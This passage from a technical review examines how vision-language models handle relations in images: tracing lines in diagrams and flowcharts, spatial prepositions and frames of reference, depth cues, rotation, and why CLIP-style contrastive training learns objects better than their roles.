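A reader can name a node by looking at one small part of the image, but may have to trace a line across the whole image, past other lines, to follow a connection. Where two lines cross, four line segments meet, and the reader has to decide which of them belong together. Going straight on usually works, but a bend near the crossing can make the wrong choice look just as good. A reader who gets each crossing right 95% of the time will get five in a row right only 77% of the time. In dense diagrams, lines also run side by side or end close together, which makes it hard to tell which one an arrowhead belongs to.

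The reader also has to keep track of which line they are on. *Visual Marking as a Native Reasoning Capability for Multimodal LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is hard to record in text. In its method, SelfMark, a model first predicts which parts of the image a line covers. A small network turns that prediction into extra visual tokens, similar to those for a line drawn on a blank page, and the model answers using these tokens and the original image. When correct marks replaced the predicted ones, accuracy on line tracing reached 99.8%. Correct marks nearly give the answer away, so this result mainly shows that reading off the end of a marked line is easy and that the hard part is following the line.

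*TRACE* (2026) describes the same difficulty with real cables of the same colour. ChatGPT 5.2 and Google's image model Nano Banana Pro each had to recolour the individual cables in 40 photographs. Neither could reliably follow a cable through crossings and clutter, and both often invented pieces of cable or lost parts of real ones. Recolouring also requires image editing, so some of these errors may come from editing rather than perception.

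Guo and colleagues measured tracing more directly on 120 Knossos diagrams. They told GPT-5.6 which nodes each line connected and asked it for five points along the line. On images of 900 by 630 pixels, the points were off by an average of 18 pixels in food webs and 20 in circuits, compared with 7 to 8 in the other four domains. GPT-5.6 also has its lowest edge scores on food webs and circuits. This overlap supports the idea that it loses connections because it follows lines poorly, and suggests that misidentified components aren't the only problem in circuits.

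### Listing the nodes first

Ariadne, the method that Guo and colleagues propose, splits the task into smaller ones. For the food web with the fox and the owl, it would work like this:

1. The model lists the nodes (grass, rabbit, mouse, fox and owl) and gives the position of each in the image.
2. A program divides the list into groups of about three.
3. The model receives the image, the full list and the first group. It reports only the arrows that start at grass, rabbit or mouse, though they can end at any of the five nodes.
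4. The model does the same for fox and owl. Nothing in this food web eats them, so it reports no arrows.
5. The program merges the answers into one graph. Each arrow has exactly one starting node, so it belongs to exactly one group.

Guo and colleagues trained small open models on the 18,000 Knossos training diagrams to carry out these steps. They also trained a model to write the whole graph at once, which makes it possible to separate the effect of training from the effect of splitting the task. The scores are edge F1.

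| Model | Whole graph at once | Nodes first, then edges |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, untrained | 46.1 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, trained on Knossos | 80.0 | 91.6 |
| GPT-5.6 | 81.1 | 77.1 |

Training alone added 34 points, and splitting the task added another 12. Without training, the split added only three. The model's node F1 stayed between 95 and 98 in all four conditions, so almost all of the improvement was in the connections.

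Some of the 12 points may come from extra training. One pass through 18,000 whole graphs takes 1,125 training steps at the batch size Guo and colleagues used, but the model that predicts edges in groups trained for 5,960 steps because each diagram yields several groups.

GPT-5.6 did worse with the split, although it used 2.8 times as many tokens. Guo and colleagues suggest that frontier models may already be able to extract entities and relations together. Another possible reason is that a plain line counts as two edges, one starting from each node it connects. If those nodes are in different groups, GPT-5.6 has to find the line twice.

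Qwen3-VL-8B could recover most connections after training on enough fully labelled diagrams, so its architecture doesn't prevent it from doing so, at least on diagrams from the same generator. The result doesn't show which part of the model caused the earlier failures, because the training adjusted the vision encoder, the adapter and the language model together.

### Real diagrams

The same group had already published TopoBench-180, a set of 180 diagrams from sources such as textbooks, Wikipedia and research papers. In *TopoAgent*, Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o draft a graph for each diagram, which people then corrected. The set has 54 web-style diagrams, such as food webs, where most connections are arrows, and 126 network diagrams, where most are plain or two-way lines.

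On the web-style diagrams, GPT-4o scored 93.3 on nodes and 32.8 on edges. In TopoAgent, a multi-step method that uses GPT-4o, having the model consider only one node at a time raised the share of arrows found from 37.2% to 49.9%, while precision barely changed. GPT-4o had therefore missed many arrows that it was able to read.

Newer models do much better. On the web-style diagrams, Claude Opus 5 scored 93.6 on nodes and 81.2 on edges, and GPT-5.6 scored 96.4 and 80.3. The gap between node and edge scores has fallen from 61 points to between 12 and 16, about the same as GPT-5.6's gap on Knossos. However, many of these diagrams come from AI2D, a collection of school science diagrams that has been public since 2016, so newer models may have seen some of them in training or may know the relations from biology. On 108 of the network diagrams, where labels are harder to recover, GPT-5.6 scored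 87.5 on nodes and 68.7 on edges. If it identifies both endpoints of an edge about 77% of the time (0.875 × 0.875), node errors could explain most of the missing edges.

Ariadne's gains carried over only partly. Its Qwen version averaged 60.9 on edges across the two styles, compared with 47.0 for the untrained model. To find out why, Guo and colleagues kept the trained edge predictor and changed the list of nodes it received. Nodes from the untrained Qwen3-VL-8B, which was better at listing nodes in real diagrams, raised the edge score to 67.3. A perfect list raised it to 78.2. Node errors therefore account for a good deal of Ariadne's shortfall, but they don't explain the remaining gap of about 22 points to a score of 100.

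The 78.2 comes from a small model trained on generated diagrams, so other models could score higher. GPT-5.6 averaged 74.5 on the same diagrams without any help with the nodes.

Results on figures from research papers are far less encouraging. *SciFigBench* (Wu, Li et al., 2026) collects 4,352 figures that illustrate the methods of AI papers. In one task, models had to judge whether an arrow ran directly from one highlighted part of a figure to another. When the correct answer was no, some pairs had an arrow in the opposite direction, and others were connected only through a third part. GPT-5.5 scored 55.8%, where chance is 50%. It answered only about 430 of these questions, and random guessing on that many would score within about five points of 50% in 95% of cases. The best model, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, reached 67.3%. On a separate task, reading highlighted labels in order, GPT-5.5 scored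 76.8.

When the researchers added a second image that isolated the arrows and marked their heads and tails, Qwen3.5-VL-27B's score on the arrow question rose from 59.2% to 70.1%. In a check with the smaller 9B model, the marks helped only when they were correct. Its score rose from 50.8% to 56.6% with real marks, but was 49.9% with random ones. The automatic process that produced the real marks makes some errors, so better marks might help more.

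### Why some flowcharts are nearly solved

Some of the best results in the field come from flowcharts. In *Flowchart2Mermaid*, Deka and Devereux (2025) had five models convert 200 flowcharts from the public FlowVQA dataset into Mermaid, a text format for diagrams. Gemini 2.5 Flash had an F1 of 98.6 on entities and 97.6 on relations. GPT-4o, which scored only 41.2 on Knossos edges, had 94.6 and 91.4. GPT-4.1 graded the outputs and may have scored them too high, but exact matching also gives high scores on this dataset.

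These flowcharts require little line-following. A sample of 40 had an average of 21 nodes and 24 edges, so most boxes have a single arrow to the next box. The text also usually makes the order of the steps clear. As the earlier examples with GPT-4o showed, a model can use layout and labels to infer connections without tracing them.

Checking a proposed connection on these charts is also easy. In *An Online Reference-Free Evaluation Framework for Flowchart Image-to-Code Generation*, Nguyen, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro whether each node and edge listed by another model was in the image. Gemini's F1 averaged about 98, and it accepted about 2% of the false items. This kind of check can catch invented connections, but it can't find connections the other model missed.

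Industrial flowcharts are much harder. *EdgeFlow* (Dou, Hassani and Wei, 2026) tested models on 52 flowcharts from Huawei's internal documents, many with scanning noise, overlapping lines or unusual notation. Qwen3-VL-32B scored 63.8 on nodes and 48.9 on edges, compared with 91.7 and 88.9 on FlowVQA, even though the industrial charts had half as many nodes. To make the connections clearer, EdgeFlow gives the model a second image that shows only the outlines and lines in the chart. The Canny edge detector, a standard algorithm, produces this image by marking where brightness changes sharply.

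With this outline image, the model's edge F1 rose from 48.9 to 65.9 on the industrial charts, but only from 88.9 to 90.4 on FlowVQA. Dou and colleagues conclude that models read text well and misperceive connections, but their numbers don't support this. Node F1 rose about as much, from 63.8 to 81.2, and an edge could count as correct only if the labels at both ends matched exactly. If 81% of labels are right, both should be right for about 66% of edges, which is almost exactly the edge score. The outline image seems to have helped the model read noisy charts in general.

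The gains are also fragile. Dou and colleagues chose the detector's settings on the same 52 charts they used for the final comparison. For a second model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, five of the six settings they tried gave a lower edge score than using no outline image.

Small errors matter a lot when someone needs the whole chart. Huawei's engineers use flowcharts to derive test cases. Each test case follows a path from start to finish, so one wrong label or missing arrow breaks every path that should include it. Even with the outline image, Qwen3-VL-32B had a path F1 of only 29.4.

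*ChartArena* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 300 flowcharts in English and Chinese, including photos of printed and hand-drawn ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, with 65.6 on the English charts and 63.1 on the Chinese ones. GPT-5 scored 58.1 and 35.3. The score combines nodes and edges, so it can't measure the gap between them, but it confirms that models are far from reading flowcharts reliably outside clean datasets. ByteDance's Seed2.0 Pro got only 4% of the flowcharts completely right when it wrote them in Mermaid.

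The output format had a large effect too. Seed2.0 Pro scored 62.0 when it wrote its graphs in Cytoscape format and 33.8 when it used PlantUML, which handles loops and branching less easily. A model can therefore lose connections while writing down a graph, even if it has detected them in the image.

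## Relations conveyed by spatial position

Photographs don't label the relations between objects, so a model has to judge how two objects are related from their positions. Questions about position are easy to write, but a model can easily guess the answers without the image, because mugs are usually on tables and rarely under them. Kamath, Hessel and Chang note in *What's "up" with vision-language models?* (2023) that GPT-1, a language model that can't process images, scored 27 points above chance on the spatial questions of one earlier test.

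The What's Up test uses photographs taken specifically so that a model cannot score well by ignoring the image. Each set shows the same two objects in four arrangements, for example a mug on, under, to the left of and to the right of a table. The camera stays on a tripod and only one object moves. The model sees one photograph and chooses among four captions that differ only in the preposition. In the mug set, always choosing "on" would be right for one photograph in four, which is no better than chance. The test has 205 sets, or 820 photographs. In about half of the sets, both objects are on a black tabletop, and "in front of" and "behind" replace "on" and "under".

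People chose the right caption for all 100 photographs in a sample. The best of the 18 models scored 47.8%, and two standard versions of CLIP scored 31.0% and 26.1%. All four captions name the same objects, so What's Up doesn't measure object recognition. The closest thing to a control is a test in which Kamath and colleagues edited 25 of the objects to be red, yellow, green or blue. Four CLIP-based models always picked the caption with the right colour, but averaged 31% on the prepositions. This shows that the models could identify the objects' colours, but not necessarily that they could name the objects.

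Liu, Emerson and Collier (2022), in *Visual Spatial Reasoning*, had controlled for guessing in a different way. Their dataset, VSR, has 10,972 pairs of a photograph and a caption, and covers 66 relations, such as "inside" and "facing". An annotator received two photographs with the same kinds of object, such as a cat and a laptop, and chose a relation that was true of one photograph and false of the other. Because each caption was initially paired with both photographs, its wording is little help in guessing whether it is true.

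People scored 95.4% on VSR, where chance is 50%. The best of four models, LXMERT, scored 70.1% after training on 7,680 examples, and CLIP scored 56.0% without such training. The trained models were close to chance on relations that depend on which way an object faces. VSR does not score object recognition separately, so these results do not show how much of the gap between the models and people came from the relations.

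### Relations that current models have solved

Vision-language models can now identify left, right, on and under almost perfectly when two objects are clearly visible against a plain background. In *When Repair Accuracy Misleads*, Qi and Wang (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-8B on the What's Up benchmark, and it chose the correct caption for 97.6% of the photographs. It was correct for 99.5% of the left and right photographs and all of the "under" photographs, but for 91.4% of the "behind" photographs.

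The form of the question still affects accuracy. Qi and Wang asked Qwen3-VL-8B yes/no questions about the true relation and its opposite, and required both answers to be right. The model scored 95.6% overall but only 84.5% on the "under" photographs. It had chosen the right caption for all of those photographs, so its yes/no errors don't come from a failure to detect the arrangement.

Asking a model to reason in writing can also lower its score. *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong* (2026) tests the Qwen models on paired "twin" scenes. When they answered directly, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 54.0%, Qwen3-VL-8B 81.1% and Qwen3-VL-32B 96.4%. A short written chain of reasoning reduced the 32B model's score to 89.6%.

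Dual encoders have not made the same progress. *Discarded or Unreachable?* (Mostajabdaveh and Zhou, 2026) tested whether ten of them, including the recent SigLIP 2 models, could choose which of two What's Up photographs matched a caption about left or right. The ten averaged 50.2%, where chance is 50%, even though their pooled embeddings often contain the answer.

Common sense still influences frontier models when an arrangement is unusual. In the multiple-choice part of *CDH-Bench* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94% on questions about relations that fit common sense and 82% on those that contradict it. Its score on questions about objects' attributes fell almost as much, from 93% to 84%, so this weakness is not specific to relations.

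### Above and below in ordinary photographs

Qi and Wang also wrote pairs of yes/no questions about photographs from COCO and GQA, two large annotated collections. The two questions in a pair have opposite answers, and a model gets credit only if it answers both correctly. One of the authors labelled a sample by eye, because the collections' own annotations are unreliable. Of 100 checked pairs that Qwen3-VL-8B had supposedly got wrong, 37 had a wrong label.

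| Question | Pairs that Qwen3-VL-8B got right (%) |
|---|---|
| Is the object present? | 95.9 |
| Left or right? | 91.8 |
| Above or below? | 42.9 |

The model scored 66.7% on all the spatial questions together, 29 points below its 95.9% on objects. Nearly all of that gap comes from the above-below questions. The model scored 91.8% on left-right questions, but the sample has only about 70 left-right pairs, too few to distinguish that score from the object score with any confidence. The object and spatial questions use the same collections, though not necessarily the same photographs, so the comparison is reasonable but imperfect.

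The wording of the questions doesn't explain the result. Qi and Wang trained a simple classifier on the text of similar questions, and it got 68.0% of the spatial pairs right without any images, slightly more than Qwen3-VL-8B got right with images. But Qwen3-VL-8B did no worse on the spatial pairs that the classifier got wrong, scoring 70.8% on them.

A better explanation may be that "above" can mean either higher in the picture or physically over something. The labels use the first meaning, and one of the paper's example questions is whether there is a car above a skateboard. A car parked behind a skateboard usually appears higher in the picture, but few people would say it is above the skateboard. In What's Up, where one object is physically over the other, Qwen3-VL-8B handled the same two words well, getting 96.1% of the "under" photographs right and agreeing that the object was "above"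 in 99.0% of the "on" photographs.

Training results support this explanation only in part. Qi and Wang trained Qwen3-VL-8B on questions of this kind without changing its vision encoder or adapter, and its score on above and below rose from 42.9% to 95.6%. The visual tokens must therefore have contained the information already. But the trained model labelled an object on a table as "above" it in only 46.0% of the What's Up photographs. Judging by height in the picture would also give the right answer in those photographs, so the model had not just learned that rule.

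Another dataset also suggests that recent models have more trouble with the vertical direction. In *SEER* (2026), a model first locates the two objects without seeing the answer options, and the method then uses these locations as evidence. On 2,434 questions about indoor scenes, this raised a Qwen3 model's accuracy by 7 points for "above", 8 for "below" and 4 for "left", but lowered it by 2 for "right". The study also checked how well the model located objects in the same images. The model gave usable locations for 99.7% of the questions, but its boxes overlapped the official ones by only about 0.36 on average, where 1 is a perfect match. Some of its spatial errors could therefore come from locating the objects badly.

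Many spatial questions about ordinary photographs also have no clear answer. Qi and Wang's annotator labelled 372 pairs of spatial questions. In 153 pairs, at least one question couldn't be answered from the image, and in another 68 the annotator gave both questions the same answer. A test that keeps such items makes models look worse than they are.

### Depth and the flat picture

Frontier models can usually tell which object is farther away but have trouble comparing sizes and gaps at different depths. On the real-world scenes in *Ropedia Xperience 2* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 91.6% on depth, 97.6% on height and 92.8% on relative position, but only 27.4% on distance. Some questions require a number instead of a choice, which may explain part of the low distance score.

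*CueClash* (Dan, 2026) measures how much models rely on the flat picture. One computer-generated scene shows a pink cube near the camera, with a purple cylinder and an orange sphere farther back. In the picture, the cube is 132 pixels wide and the gap between the other two objects is 60 pixels, so the cube looks too wide to fit between them. In the 3D scene, the cube is 1.12 units wide and the gap is 1.85, so it does fit. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash all answered that it doesn't. Given an overhead map of the scene as well, all three answered correctly.

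The test has statements about which object is closer or taller, whether two objects touch, whether one is between two others, and whether one fits through a gap. For each relation, Dan picked a shortcut that uses only the picture, such as comparing widths in pixels. The shortcut gives the right answer for exactly half of the statements, so a model that relies on it entirely scores 50%.

The models scored 76% to 86% overall at low reasoning effort. Their errors on the "fits" statements follow the shortcut closely:

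| "Fits" statements, medium difficulty | Shortcut right (%) | Shortcut wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100 | 68 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 95 | 50 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98 | 33 |

More reasoning reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. At high reasoning effort, GPT-5.5's accuracy on cases where the shortcut is wrong rose from 33% to 57%, and the difference between the two columns for Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 32 points to 10.

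These errors arise when the models work out the three-dimensional layout from the picture, not when they find the objects or interpret the relations. When Dan asked Claude Opus 5.5 only to draw boxes around the objects, the median overlap with the true boxes was 0.977. When the models received each object's position on the ground as text, along with exact definitions of the relations, they answered 99% to 100% of the statements correctly. The result for Claude Opus 5.5 is one of the few for frontier models that show a real gap between recognising objects and recognising relations, because both were tested on the same images.

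Dan also asked the models to draw each scene from above. Their maps mostly put the objects in the right order of depth but compressed the distances between near and far objects. GPT-5.5's maps were about as compressed as the picture, while Claude Opus 5.5 corrected about 60% of the distortion. People also correct for depth only partly, and earlier studies of people looking at real scenes found a correction about as large as Claude Opus 5.5's. Dan did not test people on CueClash, so it's unclear how far below human performance the models are.

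The same shortcut misleads models in real photographs. Objects lower in the frame are usually nearer. On photographs from CV-Bench, an existing test, the three models did 10 to 22 points worse when the lower object was farther away.

Questions about hidden objects or contacts test inference about things the image doesn't show, so low scores on them are not evidence that a model misreads visible relations. In CueClash, Claude Opus 5.5 was right about only 10% of the contacts hidden behind another object. In *StateSight* (2026), models had to reconstruct partly hidden layouts, such as towers of blocks. GPT-5.5 scored between 28% and 59% on the three tasks and Claude Sonnet 5 between 7% and 53%, while people did considerably better. The models often left out hidden supports.

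### Several relations in one sentence

A description can combine relations. For example, it might identify a branch to the right of a log that is behind a bear. Tumu and Kordjamshidi (2025), in *Exploring Spatial Language Grounding Through Referring Expressions*, gave older models such descriptions and asked them to draw a box around the object. An answer counted as correct if its overlap with the true box was above 0.5.

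| Relations in the description | Grounding DINO (%) | LLaVA (%) | MGA-Net (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.9 | 42.9 | 62.4 |
| Two | 68.5 to 70.7 | 30.3 to 31.6 | 59.4 to 63.2 |
| Three | 67.8 | 30.2 | 65.2 |

Including a single relation in the description made little difference to the accuracy of LLaVA or Grounding DINO, an object detector that accepts text. Averaged over all the descriptions with one relation, Grounding DINO scored about 74% and LLaVA about 40%. Accuracy fell with a second relation but hardly fell further with a third, although only 180 descriptions have three. MGA-Net, a specialised network that breaks a description into parts, showed no steady decline as the number of relations increased.

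Tumu and Kordjamshidi included an object baseline on the same images. A detector given only the object's name, without the rest of the description, found the right object 56.3% of the time. LLaVA scored only 35.0% overall, so much of its trouble was probably with drawing boxes, and its 12-point drop is weak evidence about relations. Grounding DINO scored 70.9%, above the baseline, so its smaller drop is more informative. But each added relation also adds another object to find, so the drop may not come from the relations themselves.

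The kind of relation mattered as much as the number of relations. Grounding DINO scored 80.7% on descriptions with "near" or a similar word, but 69.1% on the group with words such as "left", "behind" and "above". Tumu and Kordjamshidi also found that all three models often ignored the word "not", as in "the fence that is not to the left of the man".

### When "left" has two correct readings

One of the VSR photographs shows a potted plant beside a bench. The plant is to the left of the bench for the viewer, but to the right for someone sitting on the bench. Both descriptions are correct English. The first uses a relative frame of reference, which depends on the viewer, and the second uses an intrinsic frame, which depends on the front of the object.

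VSR counts a caption as true if it is true in either the viewer's or the object's frame of reference. Of 616 true captions about left and right, 84% were true only in the viewer's frame, 11% only in the object's and 5% in both. A model that always used the viewer's frame would get 11% of these captions wrong even if it located every object correctly. All three models trained on VSR made this "error" about the plant and the bench.

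*Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces COMFORT, a test designed to separate such differences of convention from real mistakes. In its computer-generated scenes, a basketball circles an object with a clear front, such as a car or a sofa, while a person stands nearby. Models must judge whether the ball is, for example, to the left of the car. Some prompts leave the viewpoint open, and others specify the camera's, the person's or the car's.

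When the prompt did not specify a viewpoint, GPT-4o and most of the other eight models answered from the camera's viewpoint, as English speakers usually do. It is unfair for a test to mark this convention wrong. But the models also did badly when the prompt specified another viewpoint, which is a real failure. GPT-4o scored 78.3% from the camera's viewpoint, but its published average over all three viewpoints was 60.3%, so it averaged only about 51% on the other two, where chance is 50%. These models are from 2024, and newer ones may switch viewpoint more easily.

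Languages also have different conventions for describing position. English speakers say that a ball is "in front of" a tree if it is between them and the tree. Hausa speakers usually mean that the ball is on the far side. Tamil speakers usually reverse left and right, as if the object were facing them. GPT-4o followed the English convention in both Hausa and Tamil, so its answers could be wrong for a Tamil speaker even when it had located everything correctly.

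Lee and colleagues tested object recognition on the same scenes by asking about one object that was present and one that was not. GPT-4o had an F1 of 94.5, so its near-chance results from other viewpoints don't come from failing to recognise the objects. GLaMM is a less clear example of a model that recognises objects but not their positions. It scored 99.8 on objects and 47.2% on spatial questions from the camera's viewpoint, which Lee and colleagues take to show that recognising objects well doesn't guarantee spatial understanding. But a model that always answered yes would also score exactly 47.2%. GLaMM's probability of answering yes followed the ball's position more closely than GPT-4o's did, so its main problem seems to be a bias towards yes.

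### Rotated and degraded images

Rotating a photograph creates a similar ambiguity. If a dog is to the left of a sofa, turning the picture 90 degrees clockwise puts the dog above the sofa on the screen. In *When Relations Break*, Shin, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) still counted the original answers as correct, on the grounds that people mentally turn the picture upright. A model that describes the picture as displayed therefore loses points.

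| Accuracy before and after rotation (%) | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMRel | 89.8 → 58.8 | 90.9 → 53.3 | 64.0 → 30.5 |
| R-Bench | 80.2 → 78.5 | 76.0 → 48.9 | 79.7 → 72.7 |
| Reefknot, multiple choice | 88.5 → 82.6 | 86.1 → 80.9 | 80.1 → 73.3 |

The largest drops are on MMRel, which includes many questions about position. A man riding a horse is still riding it after the rotation, so accuracy should fall less on questions about actions. The smaller drops for GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on R-Bench fit this, so part of the effect is probably a difference of convention. That difference can't explain the whole effect, since Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 27 points on R-Bench. Telling GPT-5.1 about the rotation barely helped on Reefknot, a third set of relation questions. When a separate program turned the images upright first, GPT-5.1 scored within half a point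 of its original accuracy on the multiple-choice questions.

Mild blur, noise, pixelation and oversaturated colours had smaller effects. On Reefknot's multiple-choice questions, GPT-5.1's score fell from 74.1% to between 62% and 65% on perceptual relations, such as position, and from 95.4% to about 92% on actions and interactions. On MMRel it fell by 3 to 4 points.

Shin and colleagues also report losses of 9 to 12 points on R-Bench, but this seems to be an arithmetic mistake. Their figures match what they would get by subtracting the scores on distorted images from GPT-5.1's MMRel score (89.8%) instead of its R-Bench score (80.2%). Against the R-Bench baseline, GPT-5.1 lost about 2 points with oversaturated colours and nothing with the other three distortions.

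None of these experiments tested whether the models could name the objects in the rotated or degraded images. Blur that hides which of two animals is on the left may also hide what the animals are, so the results don't show that poor image quality harms the recognition of relations more than the recognition of objects.

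## Why matching images with captions teaches objects better than relations

Dual encoders still score near chance at telling left from right in the What's Up photographs, while Qwen3-VL-8B, a generative VLM, is almost perfect. Dual encoders learn by matching images with captions, and this training heavily penalises a model for missing an object but barely penalises it for mixing up which object is on the left.

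### The contrastive loss

CLIP trains on batches of N images, each with its own caption. The similarity s(j, k) is the inner product of the vectors for image j and caption k, both scaled to length 1. The loss for image j is:

loss(j) = −log( exp(s(j, j)/τ) / Σₖ exp(s(j, k)/τ) )

The numerator measures how well the image matches its own caption. The denominator sums the same quantity over all N captions in the batch, so the fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the true caption. Dividing by the temperature τ, a small positive number, magnifies differences in similarity. The negative logarithm is zero when the probability is 1 and grows as the probability falls. CLIP also computes this loss for each caption against all N images and averages the two losses.

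Nothing in the formula refers to objects or relations. What a model has to learn depends on the other captions in the batch, which researchers call negatives.

### How rarely a reversed caption appears

CLIP's batches contained 32,768 image-caption pairs. Suppose one image shows a dog to the left of a sofa, and s/τ is 30 for its own caption and 10 for each of the others. The loss for this image is then about 0.00007. If one of the other captions is replaced with the role-reversed caption, "a sofa to the left of a dog", and s/τ is 30 for that caption too, the probability of the true caption falls to one half and the loss rises to log 2, or about 0.69.

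A twin therefore raises the loss substantially when it appears, but twins are rare. Even captions that also mention a dog and a sofa usually differ from the true one in some other word, such as a colour. If, for illustration, one caption in a million is a twin of the true one, about 3% of batches contain a twin, and ignoring the order of the objects adds about 0.02 to the average loss. A model that guesses at random among all the captions has a loss of about 10.4, so in this example recognising the objects removes 99.8% of it.

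Lo (2026), in *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders*, proves a general version of this for a simplified loss with one negative per image. Any model can be modified to give all captions with the same words their average score. The modified model cannot distinguish those captions, but its loss is higher by at most log 2 times the probability that the negative is a rearrangement of the true caption, plus a second term that is negligible if the original model clearly separates captions with different words. If that probability is one in a million, the loss rises by at most about 0.0000007. Lo also proves that a model that always gets the pairing backwards has only a slightly higher loss than one that gets it right, so training would barely correct it.

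The proof concerns how much the loss depends on word order, not what a network learns. With unlimited capacity, the model with the lowest loss does tell twins apart, and a network could also learn word order as a by-product of learning something else.

In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) tested how much models need word order by having CLIP find the right caption for each of 5,000 COCO photographs. Its first choice was correct 50.3% of the time with normal captions, 42.0% when the nouns and adjectives in each caption were shuffled, and 34.1% when all the words were shuffled. Yuksekgonul and colleagues call such losses marginal, which understates a drop of about a third. But 34.1% is still far above chance, so CLIP can get most of what it needs for this task from the words in a caption, regardless of their order.

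### Why adding up word meanings loses the roles

Suppose the text encoder gives each word a fixed vector and adds them up. Write d for "dog", s for "sofa" and l for "left of":

- "dog left of sofa" becomes d + l + s.
- "sofa left of dog" becomes s + l + d.

The two sums are equal, so their inner products with any image vector are equal too. A better image encoder can't help.

Changing the preposition doesn't solve the problem. If r is the vector for "right of", the vectors for "dog left of sofa" and "dog right of sofa" differ by l − r, so the two captions can receive different scores. But if the image vector is also just a sum of the objects in the picture, the same caption still scores higher for both photographs.

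Multiplication can distinguish the objects' roles. Let d = (1, 2) be the vector for "dog" and s = (3, 1) the vector for "sofa". We multiply the located object's vector entry by entry by (1, 1) and the reference object's by (1, −1), then add the results. "Dog left of sofa" becomes (1, 2) + (3, −1) = (4, 1), and "sofa left of dog" becomes (3, 1) + (1, −2) = (4, −1). An image vector with a positive second entry matches the first caption better.

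CLIP's text encoder receives the words in order and could represent more than their sum, but its output is close to a sum. For scenes with two objects, Uselis and colleagues could account for up to 84% of the variation in CLIP's text embeddings, and up to 71% in its image embeddings, by adding one vector per concept, such as a colour or a shape. Lo compared captions that swap two colours, such as "a red car and a blue dog" and "a blue car and a red dog". A standard version of CLIP gave the two captions in each pair only slightly different embeddings, with an average distance of 0.237, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.97.

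### The first tests of word order

Thrush and colleagues introduced Winoground in 2022. Each of its 400 cases has two images and two captions that use the same words in a different order. The models of the time performed around chance. But some cases also require common sense or involve unusual images, and 400 cases are too few to compare individual relations.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues built a much larger test, ARO, with more than 50,000 cases. The relation part has 23,937 cases covering 48 relations from Visual Genome, a collection of annotated photographs. They cropped each photograph to the two objects and had the model choose between two captions, such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". The attribute part has 28,748 cases in which the wrong caption swaps the attributes of two objects.

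| Model (2022) | Attributes (%) | Relations (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 62 | 59 |
| BLIP | 88 | 59 |
| X-VLM | 87 | 73 |
| Flava | 73 | 24 |

BLIP was good at attaching attributes to the right object (feature binding) but poor at telling which object fills which role (role binding), so a model can do the first and still fail at the second. Flava chose the correct caption 24% of the time, where chance is 50%, so it usually scored the reversed caption higher. All four models scored close to chance on left and right, between 49% and 52%.

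In *Does CLIP Bind Concepts?*, first released in 2022, Lewis and colleagues tested CLIP on images of simple coloured shapes. CLIP could combine an adjective with a noun when the image showed one object, but did much worse with two. For example, it also gives a high score to the incorrect caption "a purple sphere" for an image of a purple cube and a yellow sphere. Kang, Song and colleagues reran the two-object test in *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025), and two standard versions of CLIP scored 22.2% and 20.2%, below the 25% expected by chance.

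### Tests that a model can pass without the image

A person can reject "the grass is eating the horse" without seeing the photograph. ARO also has a word-order part, where the model must pick the real caption over four scrambled versions, such as "scene with remarkable a ball blue a green behind chair". A program that only checks grammar could do well on this part.

In 2023, Hsieh and colleagues found that language models without access to the images outperformed the best vision-language models on several such tests. Their own test, SugarCrepe, uses wrong captions that are fluent and plausible, and they filtered the cases so that the text alone offers few clues about which caption is correct. A wrong caption replaces an object, attribute or relation, adds an object or attribute, or swaps two objects or attributes.

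CLIP scored 80% on the replacements, 73% on the additions and 62% on the swaps, according to *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*. A replacement or an addition changes the list of words in the caption, while a swap leaves it almost unchanged. CLIP's low score on swaps therefore isn't just due to ARO's odd captions.

### Missing information or poor alignment?

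A dual encoder can fail these tests because its vectors don't contain the pairing, or because the image and text vectors encode it in different ways. The same study gives evidence for the second explanation. Its experiments used generated scenes with two objects, such as a blue cylinder and a red cube. CLIP chose the true caption over one with the colours swapped 50% to 56% of the time, which is about the level of guessing. But a linear probe trained to read the colour of the cube from the image embedding was right 96% of the time, where chance is 12%. A probe on the text embedding was right every time.

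In a similar experiment by Uselis and colleagues, a probe identified the objects 71% of the time even when the image encoder had random weights, compared with 96% for CLIP. Training therefore accounts for less of CLIP's accuracy than a comparison with chance suggests.

A second experiment gives stronger evidence. The images contained many green spheres and red cubes, and half the images also had a single red sphere, which added no new colour or shape. A linear classifier on CLIP's image embeddings still detected the red sphere with over 80% accuracy among up to 35 objects, while an untrained network stayed at chance.

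If the two encoders store which colour belongs to which object differently, a fixed translation between them should help. The study left both encoders unchanged and trained a single matrix that multiplies the text vector before the inner product, using captions with swapped colours as negatives. On scenes not used in training, accuracy rose from 58% to 95% in one set and from 50% to 94% in another. Accuracy could not have risen this way if either encoder had discarded the colour pairing.

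This result is about colours and other attributes, though. On a test of spatial relations, a matrix trained to align the encoders on attributes did no better than plain CLIP, and it improved only when the training included spatial examples.

Uselis and colleagues offer an explanation of why the encoders disagree. CLIP's vector for a scene is roughly the sum of one vector per object, say "red cube" and "blue sphere", so a probe can find each object. But CLIP doesn't seem to build the "red cube" vector from "red" and "cube" by a general rule. When the researchers trained small networks to predict CLIP's image embeddings from the colours and shapes, the predictions for unseen combinations usually had the right colours and shapes, but had the right objects less than 20% of the time. If each encoder has its own arbitrary vector for each combination, there is little reason to expect the two to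 match on combinations that are rare in the captions.

### Can a single vector hold everything?

Kang and colleagues argue that the problem is deeper, and that no CLIP-like space can represent the basic content of images together with attribute binding, spatial relations or negation. Their argument rests on these assumptions:

- The model turns each image and each text into one vector of length 1.
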